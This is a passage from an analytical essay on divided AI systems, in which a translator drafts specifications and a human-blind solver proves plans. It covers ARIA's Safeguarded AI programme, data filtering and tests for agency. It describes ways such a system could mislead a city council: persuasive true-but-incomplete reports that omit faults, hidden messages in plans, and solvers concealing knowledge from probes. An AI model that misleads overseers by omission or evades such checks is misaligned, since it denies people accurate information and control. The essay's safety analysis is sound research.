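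The commenter asked how Dalrymple would define divergence and how these provisions would work together. The commenter argued that any plan that achieves something has countless side effects on people's futures, and could not see how the system would tell these effects, which it would have to allow, from forbidden propaganda. Another participant replied, while admitting that this was not a direct answer, that the plan already assumes worldwide agreement to follow the system's proposals, so the system might not need to persuade anyone. They added that time limits would make the system less likely to change people's values as a side effect, though they thought some interference with values was inevitable.

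Dalrymple's reply gives a good reason to worry less about what the solver says to people, since a system that hands over a plan and a proof has little opportunity to flatter or pressure anyone. But the commenter had asked how people could tell a good normative argument from a bad one, and under Dalrymple's plan people will hear such arguments from the drafting assistants. Suppose an assistant tells the council that a minimum frequency is the fairest way to protect outlying districts, and the council agrees. The solver then finds the network with the shuttle and correctly proves that it meets the specification, but the proof does not cover the conversation in which the council went wrong.

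The limit on the assistants' intelligence is meant to keep those conversations safe by preventing an assistant from inventing arguments far beyond what people can follow. But an adviser with ordinary human ability can still mislead a council, especially one who knows the subject better than the councillors do and knows what they like to hear. Drafters may also be tempted to drop the limit, because a more capable assistant could catch more omissions and write a better specification.

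### ARIA's program after its change of direction

Dalrymple developed these ideas into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original aim, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. One proposed use was balancing an electricity grid. In February 2025 ARIA sought teams to build the software platform and its human interface (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice about the call gives examples that include AI assistants for writing and reviewing world models and safety specifications, which would in effect act as translators for the people using them.

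The program changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple canceled the strand that would have developed specialized machine learning for it, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into a broader toolkit for mathematical modeling and proof. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

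ARIA no longer plans to build its own specialized AI, so the assistants that draft specifications will probably be general models from the leading companies. Those companies train their models on human writing and human feedback. They also do not limit them to human-level ability, which makes a limit on the assistants' intelligence less likely to hold. Dalrymple's 2023 answer relied on assistants whose ability the drafters could choose.

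Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), her new statement of the program's aims, she writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Those are the texts people most need to understand and audit. Progress on proofs is already rapid. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, in which off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with proofs of correctness for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. But every task began with a finished specification.

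Ammann wants tools that help people express goals and requirements, including knowledge that is hard to put into words or is spread across several parties. Other tools would help them audit specifications by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If this works, a small team could direct and check a much larger group of AI agents. She also asks whose preferences a specification should reflect, and hopes for something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That standard is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant mean by people's actual preferences, which human models tend to miss.

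Ammann's account gives some support to both views of the translator. The need for trust is concentrated in the part of the system that deals with people, which fits the relocation view. But it is also concentrated in a smaller set of texts that people can inspect, which is the kind of benefit described by the reduction view. Ammann does not settle how large this benefit is. Her approach assumes that people need not trust AI agents blindly, yet she writes that its success "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". One of her open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

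For now, the program has moved toward problems that require little understanding of people. According to the mid-2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service while developers might still have kept the riskiest models from the public, but AI progress had since ruled that out. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A rule that no message may enter a control network without a valid key depends very little on what anyone means by "strand". A bus network is closer to the work on physical systems that ARIA dropped.

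People can do much of the elicitor's job themselves, as one of the earlier projects shows. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This is slow, but it gives the modelers direct knowledge of the work, which they can compare with any specification an AI later drafts.

ARIA's cybersecurity call covers only attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. It excludes social engineering, such as talking an operator into handing over a key, which even a perfect firewall would not stop. ARIA puts purely technical attacks at 30–40% of cybercrime costs. Even for these attacks, it warns that a specification may be incomplete, so it wants an independent team to attack each verified system. Every eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. A successful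 break-in would be evidence of a missing requirement that is hard to dispute. It would be much harder to test as clearly whether a translator had misled a council.

The first round of the cybersecurity call closed on July 1, 2026, but ARIA was still accepting applications on a rolling basis. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency would announce the successful teams in the coming months. ARIA's *Funding* page listed a budget of £20 million for three to six teams to build verified components. Its *Funded projects* list showed that some of the theory projects had closed and others were still active. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

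## Can the solver be kept ignorant of people?

The reduction view depends on the solver knowing little about people. If the solver understands the council as well as the translator does, the system's most powerful search can again choose plans based on how they will look to the council. Developers control much of what a solver learns, but knowledge of people can reach it by several independent routes.

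### How knowledge of people gets in

Human writing is the main way a solver could learn about people. Language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Much of that text is about what people think and why they act, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up something about both. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this process in OLMo 2, a family of openly published models, using false-belief tasks, in which a character has missed some change and still believes what used to be true. Performance rose above chance during ordinary pretraining, after about 12.5% of the data, roughly 25 times later than basic formal language skills appeared. Larger models generally did better on false beliefs but worse when the character's belief was true.

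A solver that never saw such text would still receive specifications. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. From the rule of two buses an hour, a solver could infer that somebody minds long waits in places with few passengers. If the council adds a rule about reaching the hospital, the solver learns more about residents' lives. Better specifications reveal more about people because they include more of what people care about.

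Corrections from users are a third route. Suppose the council rejects one network after another, and the solver learns from each verdict. In the earlier example the council approved 18% of the designs. The entropy of such a verdict, which measures how much it can reveal on average, is:

−0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82 ≈ 0.68 bits

A hundred verdicts therefore carry at most about 68 bits, roughly as much as one line of printed English. But all of those bits concern what the council approves of, and according to Shah, twenty bits are enough to pick one behavior out of a million. Written objections carry far more. Developers could restart the solver from the same state after every attempt, so that corrections reach it only through a revised specification. The solver would then learn nothing from experience, and the translator would hold the whole record of what the council dislikes.

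The last route by which the solver can learn about people is the task itself. A solver can look for a proof without considering anyone's choices, but the effects of a bus network depend on who decides to ride.

### A prover that reads only mathematics

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a solver that would close most of the first route. They want AI to take over the expert work of formal verification, using an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs. It may only add to a library of formal facts. It is trained only on mathematics and computer science, including texts in ordinary language. It would learn to formalize statements, reason about them and develop related theories, but it would never learn to communicate with people about anything else. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the outside world, which would limit its potential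 to seek power.

The training plan makes it harder to keep the prover ignorant of people. An AI system more capable than many language models of 2024 would first index the literature. Language models of similar ability would extract definitions and statements and put them into formal language. The translator and prover described earlier would then improve together. Dalrymple and colleagues assume that both are large language models that can look things up. If developers build the prover from an ordinary language model, it will start with everything that model knows about people. To get the ignorant prover that the proposal describes, they would have to train a language model from scratch on the restricted texts.

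Those texts also contain some information about people. Computer science includes research on recommender systems, interface design and online fraud, which developers would have to remove. Pure mathematics is much safer, though even a textbook shows what its author expected readers to find difficult. Such a prover would contain far less information about a city council than any chatbot does. For proving theorems, the proposal seems sound if developers start from scratch.

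### Proving safety for whatever people do

A prover that knows nothing about people can still receive a world model that describes them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many world models must include human behavior. Their example of a self-driving car requires models of people and of their preferences and objectives. They doubt anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence.

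Their remedy is *nondeterminism*. The world model gives a set of things people might do, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Write *B* for the set of behaviors, *M*(*b*) for the world in which people follow behavior *b*, π for the plan and φ for the specification. The verifier must then prove:

for every *b* in *B*, π satisfies φ in *M*(*b*)

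This suits a human-blind solver, which receives the limits of what people might do and no account of why they do it.

The bus network illustrates this drawback. Suppose the council wants everyone at the central stop to be able to board the first bus. Buses arrive at even intervals, and each has room for 150 people at that stop. The plan meets the requirement if no more than 150 people arrive between one bus and the next.

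| Behavior that the world model allows | Buses needed per hour |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1,200 passengers an hour, arriving evenly | 8 |
| Any number up to 1,800 an hour, arriving evenly | 12 |
| Any number up to 1,800 an hour, with up to twice the even rate between two buses | 24 |
| Any number at any time | No number is enough |

The stop has ten buses an hour, so the proof holds for the first row and fails for the others. For it to hold for the second row, the city needs to run two more buses an hour to the stop. It cannot take them from outlying stops that are already at the minimum, so it may have to enlarge the fleet.

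Alternatively, the council could accept a weaker guarantee. Suppose the surge to 1,800 lasts no more than an hour, demand then returns to 1,200, and passengers board in the order they arrived. With ten buses an hour, the verifier could prove that nobody waits more than eighteen minutes, compared with six at normal demand.

With a probabilistic forecast, the council could keep its ten buses. If demand exceeded 1,500 on only one day in fifty, the council would have a 98% guarantee for any given day. The nondeterministic proof fails for the same plan because the plan must work in every case in the set. But the 98% depends on an accurate forecast of what people will do, which is the kind of human model the designers hoped to avoid.

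The council might want proof that the new network will reduce car traffic. If the set includes the possibility that everyone keeps driving, no network can satisfy that requirement, however many buses the city buys. The verifier could still prove what the network makes possible, for example that a resident who is at the stop by eight can be at the hospital by nine. This is often enough for safety requirements, but not for many of the benefits that a city wants from a bus network.

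Choosing which behaviors belong in the set also takes knowledge of people. A list drawn from past behavior can miss how people respond to the new system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety assessment based on earlier driving. Similarly, a plan that succeeded in making service faster might attract passengers from neighboring stops and push the central stop past 1,800. The proof would then not apply to what happens, even though every step in it was correct.

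### Which systems solved the hard problems of 2026?

AI systems can become very strong without learning about people. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go using only the rules and games against itself. Kumar and Garrabrant expected that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But few useful tasks are specified as completely as a game or have as clear a measure of success.

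A general-purpose system produced the most famous mathematical result of late 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, which *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes as a large language model. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

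According to Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A mathematics-only prover might also have been able to use such guidance, since it would have read mathematics written in ordinary language.

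It is less clear what kind of system was behind another major result. OpenAI announced in September that AI had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, credits "an advanced AI model", which could be a general system or a specialized one.

The specialized component in the Riemann work was the proof checker, which contains no information about people. This almost reverses the design with a human-blind solver, because Claude, which had learned from human writing, searched for the proof. The arrangement works well for a theorem. Once experts confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's knowledge of mathematicians hardly matters, because that knowledge can't get a false proof past the checker.

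The bus network is different because its specification is incomplete. Many networks satisfy it, including the one with the shuttle, and the solver chooses among them. A solver that understands the council could pick a network that passes every formal check but whose faults the council is unlikely to notice. Keeping the solver ignorant of people therefore matters most when the specification leaves a lot out. This tends to happen in tasks that involve people, which are also the tasks where it is hardest to keep the solver ignorant.

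The success of general models does not prove that a mathematics-only prover would have failed, because the leading companies put most of their money and computing power into general models. General models might still keep their lead because, as Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated, some human ways of thinking may be worth copying and hard to separate from information about human preferences. Competition would then push developers toward solvers trained on all available text. ARIA's decision to drop its own specialized machine learning fits this pattern.

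Even a correct proof needs explaining. Alpöge did not publish the proof as a conventional paper, and Harrison Dupré puts its length at more than 250,000 pages. Human experts unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) presents this as unusual among recent AI proofs. A prover that never learned to communicate with people would leave all of the explaining to a translator.

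### Taking knowledge out of the training data

If the best solvers begin as general language models, developers could try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing text about it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

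A blocklist flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. The stricter of two filters deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The milder one used a second program to check the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training, and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on questions that did not list the possible answers, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering also held up against up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject. Safeguards added after ordinary training failed more than ten times sooner.

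But the models could still use the missing knowledge when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A translator could therefore give a human-blind solver the few facts about people that a task requires, and the solver could use them without having learned everything else. If the translator passed along the residents' letters, the solver would get much more information about people, and filtering would not stop it from using that information.

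Anthropic obtained a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

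The model's other abilities did not drop significantly. Adding a second classifier, which had scored best on artificial test documents, slightly raised the model's dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Dangerous chemistry is fairly well defined, and a filter for knowledge of people would be much harder to test.

Filtering out single tokens can work better than filtering out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used both methods to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the best token filter, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.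 Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering much larger ones.

Rathi and Radford also recall an older finding that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents, which shows why small fragments matter. Remarks about people are far more common in English text than French phrases.

No one appears to have published an experiment that filters out knowledge of people. The closest thing is a legal proposal in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* by Martin Skladany, a law professor. He would ban research on behavioral economics and neuroscience from training data, including work on framing, loss aversion and anchoring, but he concedes that an AI might discover the same human weaknesses from the way people communicate. The OLMo 2 results suggest that this is a serious problem for the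 proposal. A model trained on millions of arguments, advertisements and novels has been exposed to many examples of loss aversion, even if the research that named it was left out.

There is a more general reason to doubt that the biology results would carry over. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering could remove knowledge of particular psychology experiments but not a general sense of what people want and overlook, which comes from almost everything people write.

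Knowledge of people would also be easy to restore, because text about people is free and plentiful. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to undoing their filter would be finding good data, and they note that the wider collection from which they took their biology documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Developers might do better to filter out something narrower, such as text about deceiving overseers. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, since it finds that what models read about AI during pretraining affects how they behave, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. Such a filter might make a solver less inclined to manipulate the council, but the solver would still know a great deal about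 people. To keep a solver ignorant of people, it is probably easier to choose a small body of text to include, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, than to remove everything about people from a large one.

### Would the ignorance last?

Paul Christiano considered a related plan in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that an AI would learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering questions honestly. Developers might prevent this by hiding facts about people, or about the training process, so that answering honestly becomes the easier of the two to learn.

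Christiano saw two ways in which an AI could come to give the answers people expect. First, it might reuse a model of people that it already had. Hiding all information about people would prevent this, but he thought some would inevitably leak, since the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts they find natural. A moderate leak might be harmless, though it would make him quite uncomfortable. Second, the AI might use what it learns from answering people's questions to convert its own picture of the world into the human one. In a divided system, the second problem falls mainly on the translator, which has to answer questions. A solver that returns only plans and proofs largely avoids it, so his argument is weaker against a human-blind solver than against an ignorant system that must also explain itself.

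Christiano's broader objection applies to the solver too. He compared the plan to *security through obscurity*, in which a system is safe only while attackers don't know how it works. Engineers prefer systems that stay safe when everything except a secret key is public, partly because they can replace a key that leaks. Nobody can change the facts about people once a solver has worked them out, and more capable solvers will need fewer clues to do so. Christiano strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well. He might have reconsidered hiding information if other approaches failed, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

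A reply to his post explains why developers would have trouble checking that a solver was still ignorant of people. They could train a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the solver's internal activity, and train the solver until the adversary fails. This works for race in Garrabrant's credit-scoring example because race varies between applicants, so the adversary has to find it in the network. General facts about people don't vary from case to case, so an adversary could learn them itself and answer correctly without extracting anything from the solver. If developers gave the adversary too little time or computing power to do that, the solver might be able to hide its knowledge from it. Developers of a mathematics-only prover would also have trouble measuring what it had inferred about people, but they could at least inspect everything it had read.

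## Do the translator and the solver together form one agent that models people?

The translator has information about people even if the solver has none. If the two behave as a single agent, the translator's information about the council can guide the solver's search, so keeping that information from the solver protects nobody. Whether they behave this way depends on how developers connect and train them.

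### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

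Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. If the odds were changed so that the cheese was on the right only 10% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that learned of the change would start heading left.

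The mouse's situation and the bus report have the same causal diagram:

choice of direction → position → cheese

choice of report → what the council believes → vote

Kenton and colleagues add a second kind of arrow, which runs from the way the world responds to the way the system chooses:

how the council responds to reports ⇢ how the system chooses its reports

To test for this arrow, developers would change how the council responds, let the system learn of the change, and see whether it chooses different reports. If it does, it is adapting its reports to their effect on people.

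An honest translator would do this too, drawing more maps if council members stopped reading tables and looked only at maps. Developers also need to know which effect the system is adapting to, and Kenton and colleagues have a way to separate goals from means. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that position was only a means. Similarly, developers could tell the system that the council's vote is final. A system that aimed at understanding would keep fitting its reports to how council members form beliefs, while one that aimed only at approval would have no reason to. The test would also have to exclude later votes, since a system might keep adapting its reports to win those.

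Such trials would be hard to run on a real council. The paper's formal guarantee also assumes that experimenters can alter every relevant part of the system and that agents always respond optimally. Tom Everitt, a co-author, commented under a forum post by zac_kenton that the work's primary value is conceptual clarification and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant to it. Developers could still try a rough version of the trials with simulated councils.

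### Where does one system end and another begin?

The result of the test depends on what counts as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every judgment of agency rests on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency could then not be an objective feature of a system.

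Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the diagram includes. They advise including the aspects of the world that matter to the people doing the analysis, if someone can measure and change them. For the bus network, these include the council's beliefs and its vote. The council is exposed to the combined output of the translator and solver, so for a safety question it makes sense to draw the boundary around everything that shapes what the council reads.

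Looking at each part of an AI system separately can miss how the parts together adapt to people. One example is a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems with rewards. A *critic* forecasts the reward for each possible action, and an *actor* takes the action with the highest forecast. Suppose the critic puts the chance that the council will approve three reports at 40%, 70% and 90%, and the actor sends the third. The critic is trained only to forecast accurately, and the actor only follows its forecasts. But if the council's tastes changed, the critic would learn to make different forecasts and the actor would send a different report.

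Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram with only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. A coarser diagram that merges the two parts into one agent gives the right answer. A translator that predicts approval and a solver that searches for the highest prediction would be a pair of this kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the same design to illustrate how two short-sighted or passive parts can together plan far ahead, though it calls discussions of such effects among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative".

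The number of components does not settle whether the translator and solver form one agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that one language model can be highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a live database, while many models that only pass messages to one another may have little effect on the world. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton's definition and treat agency as a matter of degree. On their account, a system has more agency when it is better at generating actions toward an objective, representing their outcomes, and adapting when the results change. They argue that a whole system can have more agency than any of its parts. In the bus example, the translator could represent how the council will react, and the solver could find the action that gets the best reaction.

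*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes a different formal approach, defining when components benefit from acting together. In its model, each member of a group has beliefs and a measure of welfare, and the group's belief is a weighted combination of its members' beliefs. A member benefits if its expected welfare is at least as high under the combined belief as under its own. This could help explain why components with goals of their own would cooperate, but it doesn't show whether their joint messages depend on how the council reacts, which Kenton's test is meant to determine.

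### Three ways to connect the pair

In the simplest arrangement, a translator with fixed weights reads the council's request, writes one specification and stops. The solver returns a network, and ordinary software prints the routes and waiting times in a standard format. If the council then became much easier to impress with average waits, the network and the printout would stay the same. The pair does not adapt its messages to their effect on people, so by Kenton's test it is not an agent that seeks to influence the council.

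This conclusion has two exceptions. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would be wired that way. Kenton and colleagues so count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and they say the same of a trained AI system whose weights no longer change. If developers tried fifty translators and kept the one whose specifications councils liked best, the selection process adapted to the councils even though the chosen translator cannot adapt.

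The other exception is that a language model's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed. Miehling and colleagues note that language models adapt to their context, meaning the text they are given. If the city's request mentions that the council rejected the last plan after seeing a map of it, a language model could take this into account in a single specification. Developers can check for this by running the same request with different remarks about the council and comparing the specifications.

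In the second arrangement, the translator can talk with the council and query the solver any number of times. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls a component agentic if it pursues a goal on its own, for example by generating intermediate queries, judging partial results and deciding when to stop, or if it has access to an environment. This translator pursues a goal on its own, and the council is part of an environment that it observes and affects. The solver can remain a simple component that treats every query alike.

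This pair clearly adapts its messages based on how they affect people. If the council asks why some trips need two buses, the translator can have the solver look for a network with fewer transfers, as the council would want. But if council members ask fewer questions whenever a report opens with average waits, the translator could start opening every report that way and ask the solver for networks with impressive averages. The design alone does not determine whether the pair adapts in order to inform the council or to satisfy it.

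Repeated queries also let the translator choose goals that nobody gave it. Miehling and colleagues discuss a pair in which one agent sets a subgoal for the other. Each agent can choose only how to reach a goal, but together they have some freedom over which goals to pursue, and the original request constrains each new subgoal less than the last. For example, the council asked for shorter waits without cutting off outlying districts, but by the twelfth query the translator might be asking for the network that changes the fewest routes used by people who write letters. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), it is still an open question what must carry over when one agent delegates a goal to another, including the goal's constraints, its budget and the power to revoke it.

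Replacing the real council with a model of it may not prevent this. Systems that recommend content can gain clicks by nudging users toward more extreme and predictable views. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to reward such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. They find that the proposal's safety depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and through it the recommendations, so the system is still influencing people in a goal-directed way. A translator that tries out reports on a model of the council, fitted to earlier votes, would have the same problem.

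In the third arrangement, developers train the translator and solver end to end on user satisfaction, so every score adjusts both. If councils reacted differently, training would produce different reports and different networks. The pair and its training process therefore form an agent that adapts its messages to their effect on people, with satisfaction as its objective. After training stops, the pair keeps whatever habits satisfied the councils during training, and it may adapt further through its context. The solver is no longer human-blind, because it has learned from the scores which networks people like.

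*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, for the boundary between a language model and the software around it, which handles things like permissions, memory and the decision to stop. The cut describes how a system runs and leaves open how developers trained it. When developers train tool-using models on outcomes, the models can absorb decisions that the software used to make, so the cut weakens even if the same messages still cross it. Similarly, an inspector who saw only the formulas passing from translator to solver could not tell whether developers had trained the two together.

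### Can a solver search for the most acceptable explanation?

The relocation view is strongest when it treats explanation itself as a problem for the solver. Write *R* for the set of possible reports and *A*(*m*) for the translator's estimate of the chance that the council will accept the plan after reading report *m*. The translator could ask the solver to:

choose *m* in *R* to maximize *A*(*m*)

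The solver can do this without a concept of a council, because the translator supplies the human model as a function that the solver uses in its search.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out a more benign version of this problem in full. In its example, a robot must tuck in its arm before it moves, and a person who doesn't know this will find the extra step puzzling. The software has both the robot's model of the task and the person's, and it looks for the fewest changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one. Here it only needs to add the fact that moving requires a tucked arm. The software uses a standard search method called A*, and the person's model is just one of the inputs.

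The search allows only changes that agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the robot could offer explanations that are false according to that model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives the example of a rescue team whose route is puzzling because of rubble in several places. A false explanation could be shorter than a true one, which has to mention all of the rubble. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls such false explanations lies, and suggests that a true explanation could also be a lie by omission if it is short only because it relies on the person's false beliefs.

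Requiring every statement to be true would not be enough for the bus network. Suppose the report has room for five of twenty facts about the plan. There are 15,504 possible reports, and a quarter of them (3,876) mention that the shuttle never leaves its district. Suppose only sixteen would persuade the council to accept the plan. If the translator drafted ten reports at random and compared them, it would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the sixteen. A solver that checked every report would be certain to find one if the translator's estimates were accurate. Although every statement in that report would be true, it would probably leave out the fact about the shuttle.

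On the relocation view, the translator's knowledge of people is therefore only part of the problem. Even when the translator and solver are separate, a modest translator could have access to a very powerful search. In Dalrymple's misuse scenario, someone had to tamper with the world model, but here an ordinary query could contain the human model.

Even honest explanation is biased in this framework, because the method of Chakraborti and colleagues changes the person's model to fit the planner's. They do mention that the person could negotiate for a change to the planner's model instead. If the council expects every route to reach the hospital and the specification doesn't require it, the specification needs to change. A search that treated the difference as the council's misunderstanding would look for the shortest explanation that persuades the council to drop a correct objection.

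### Which limits on queries would prevent this?

The solver can amplify the translator's human model only if several conditions hold at once. The translator must have some reason to give the solver a problem that would have this effect, and whether it does depends on its training and instructions. The other conditions concern the connection between the two components, which developers can restrict.

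| What the search needs | A limit that would block it | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|
| A human model in a form the solver can use | People write the world model, and the translator may add only requirements about routes, times and budgets | The solver can't help with explanations |
| Enough scored drafts to search through | Caps on the number and size of queries | Fewer chances to correct a specification |
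| Reactions that improve the human model | No new queries once the council has seen a report, unless a person approves them | Slower revisions |
| A way for the chosen message to reach people | The solver returns only a short plan and a proof | Complicated plans may not fit |

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks from the formula. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the person's model was available in the same formal language as the robot's, and acknowledged that in practice the system would have to learn it. What a language model has learned about what a council will accept is spread across billions of numbers, and the translator may be unable to write it down as a formula. It could instead score drafts one at a time as the solver proposes them, but that takes a great many exchanges, and a cap on exchanges would prevent it. In the example above, a cap of ten scored drafts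 would bring the chance of finding a persuasive report back to about 1%.

Limiting the number of queries does little if the translator can put a whole human model into one query, so developers also need to limit what the queries contain. Checking variable names would be a weak safeguard, since the same equations can describe bus loads or opinions. It is safer for people to fix the world model in advance and let the translator add only requirements about quantities already in it.

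A powerful search for the report with the highest predicted approval will tend to find reports that the human model overrates, and these may fail with the real council. Such errors weaken the relocation argument when the pair gets only one attempt, but they offer less protection when the translator can watch the council's reactions and correct its model after each report.

The search is also difficult, which gives some protection, but mainly against weak solvers. In one block-stacking problem, Chakraborti and colleagues needed about 18 seconds to find the shortest explanation when the two models differed in three places, and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. A much stronger solver might handle far larger differences.

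*A list of core AI safety problems* offers a precedent for the last condition. Dalrymple wants to limit and penalize the complexity of the plans that leave the system, so that a superintelligence has no room to hide messages in them. The translator would still write the report to the council, but without the solver's help.

These limits have a drawback, because a solver that could search for explanations might help people understand difficult plans. Developers could let it search only for explanations that meet a stricter standard than truth. Chakraborti and colleagues define a *monotonic* explanation as one that still works whatever else the person later learns about the planner's model. A similar rule for the council would reject any report whose conclusion another true fact about the plan could overturn, including a report that left out the shuttle. In one of the team's rover problems,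 monotonic explanations took about twenty times as long to find as the shortest ones. The rule would also depend on an accurate model of what would change the council's mind.

The separation does make a bad query easier to notice. A single model could search for the most persuasive report without leaving any record that people can read. In a divided system, the translator has to send the problem across an interface, where developers can log, limit or refuse it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists these advantages but warns that such an interface can look more transparent than it is, because the reasons a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its output.

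### When knowledge, goals and planning stay apart

The opposing case starts from the fact that an agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting, and that these can come from different sources. For example, when a navigation app plans a route to the hospital, the goal of getting there comes from the driver. Adding an encyclopedia to the app would not give it a goal of its own.

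The bus system could work the same way. The council sets the goal, the translator interprets the council's words, the solver plans, and city staff run the buses. If nothing in the software selects reports by their effect on the council, the software as a whole pursues no goal concerning the council. The council and its software do form an agent together, as a driver and an app do, but that agent's goal is the council's.

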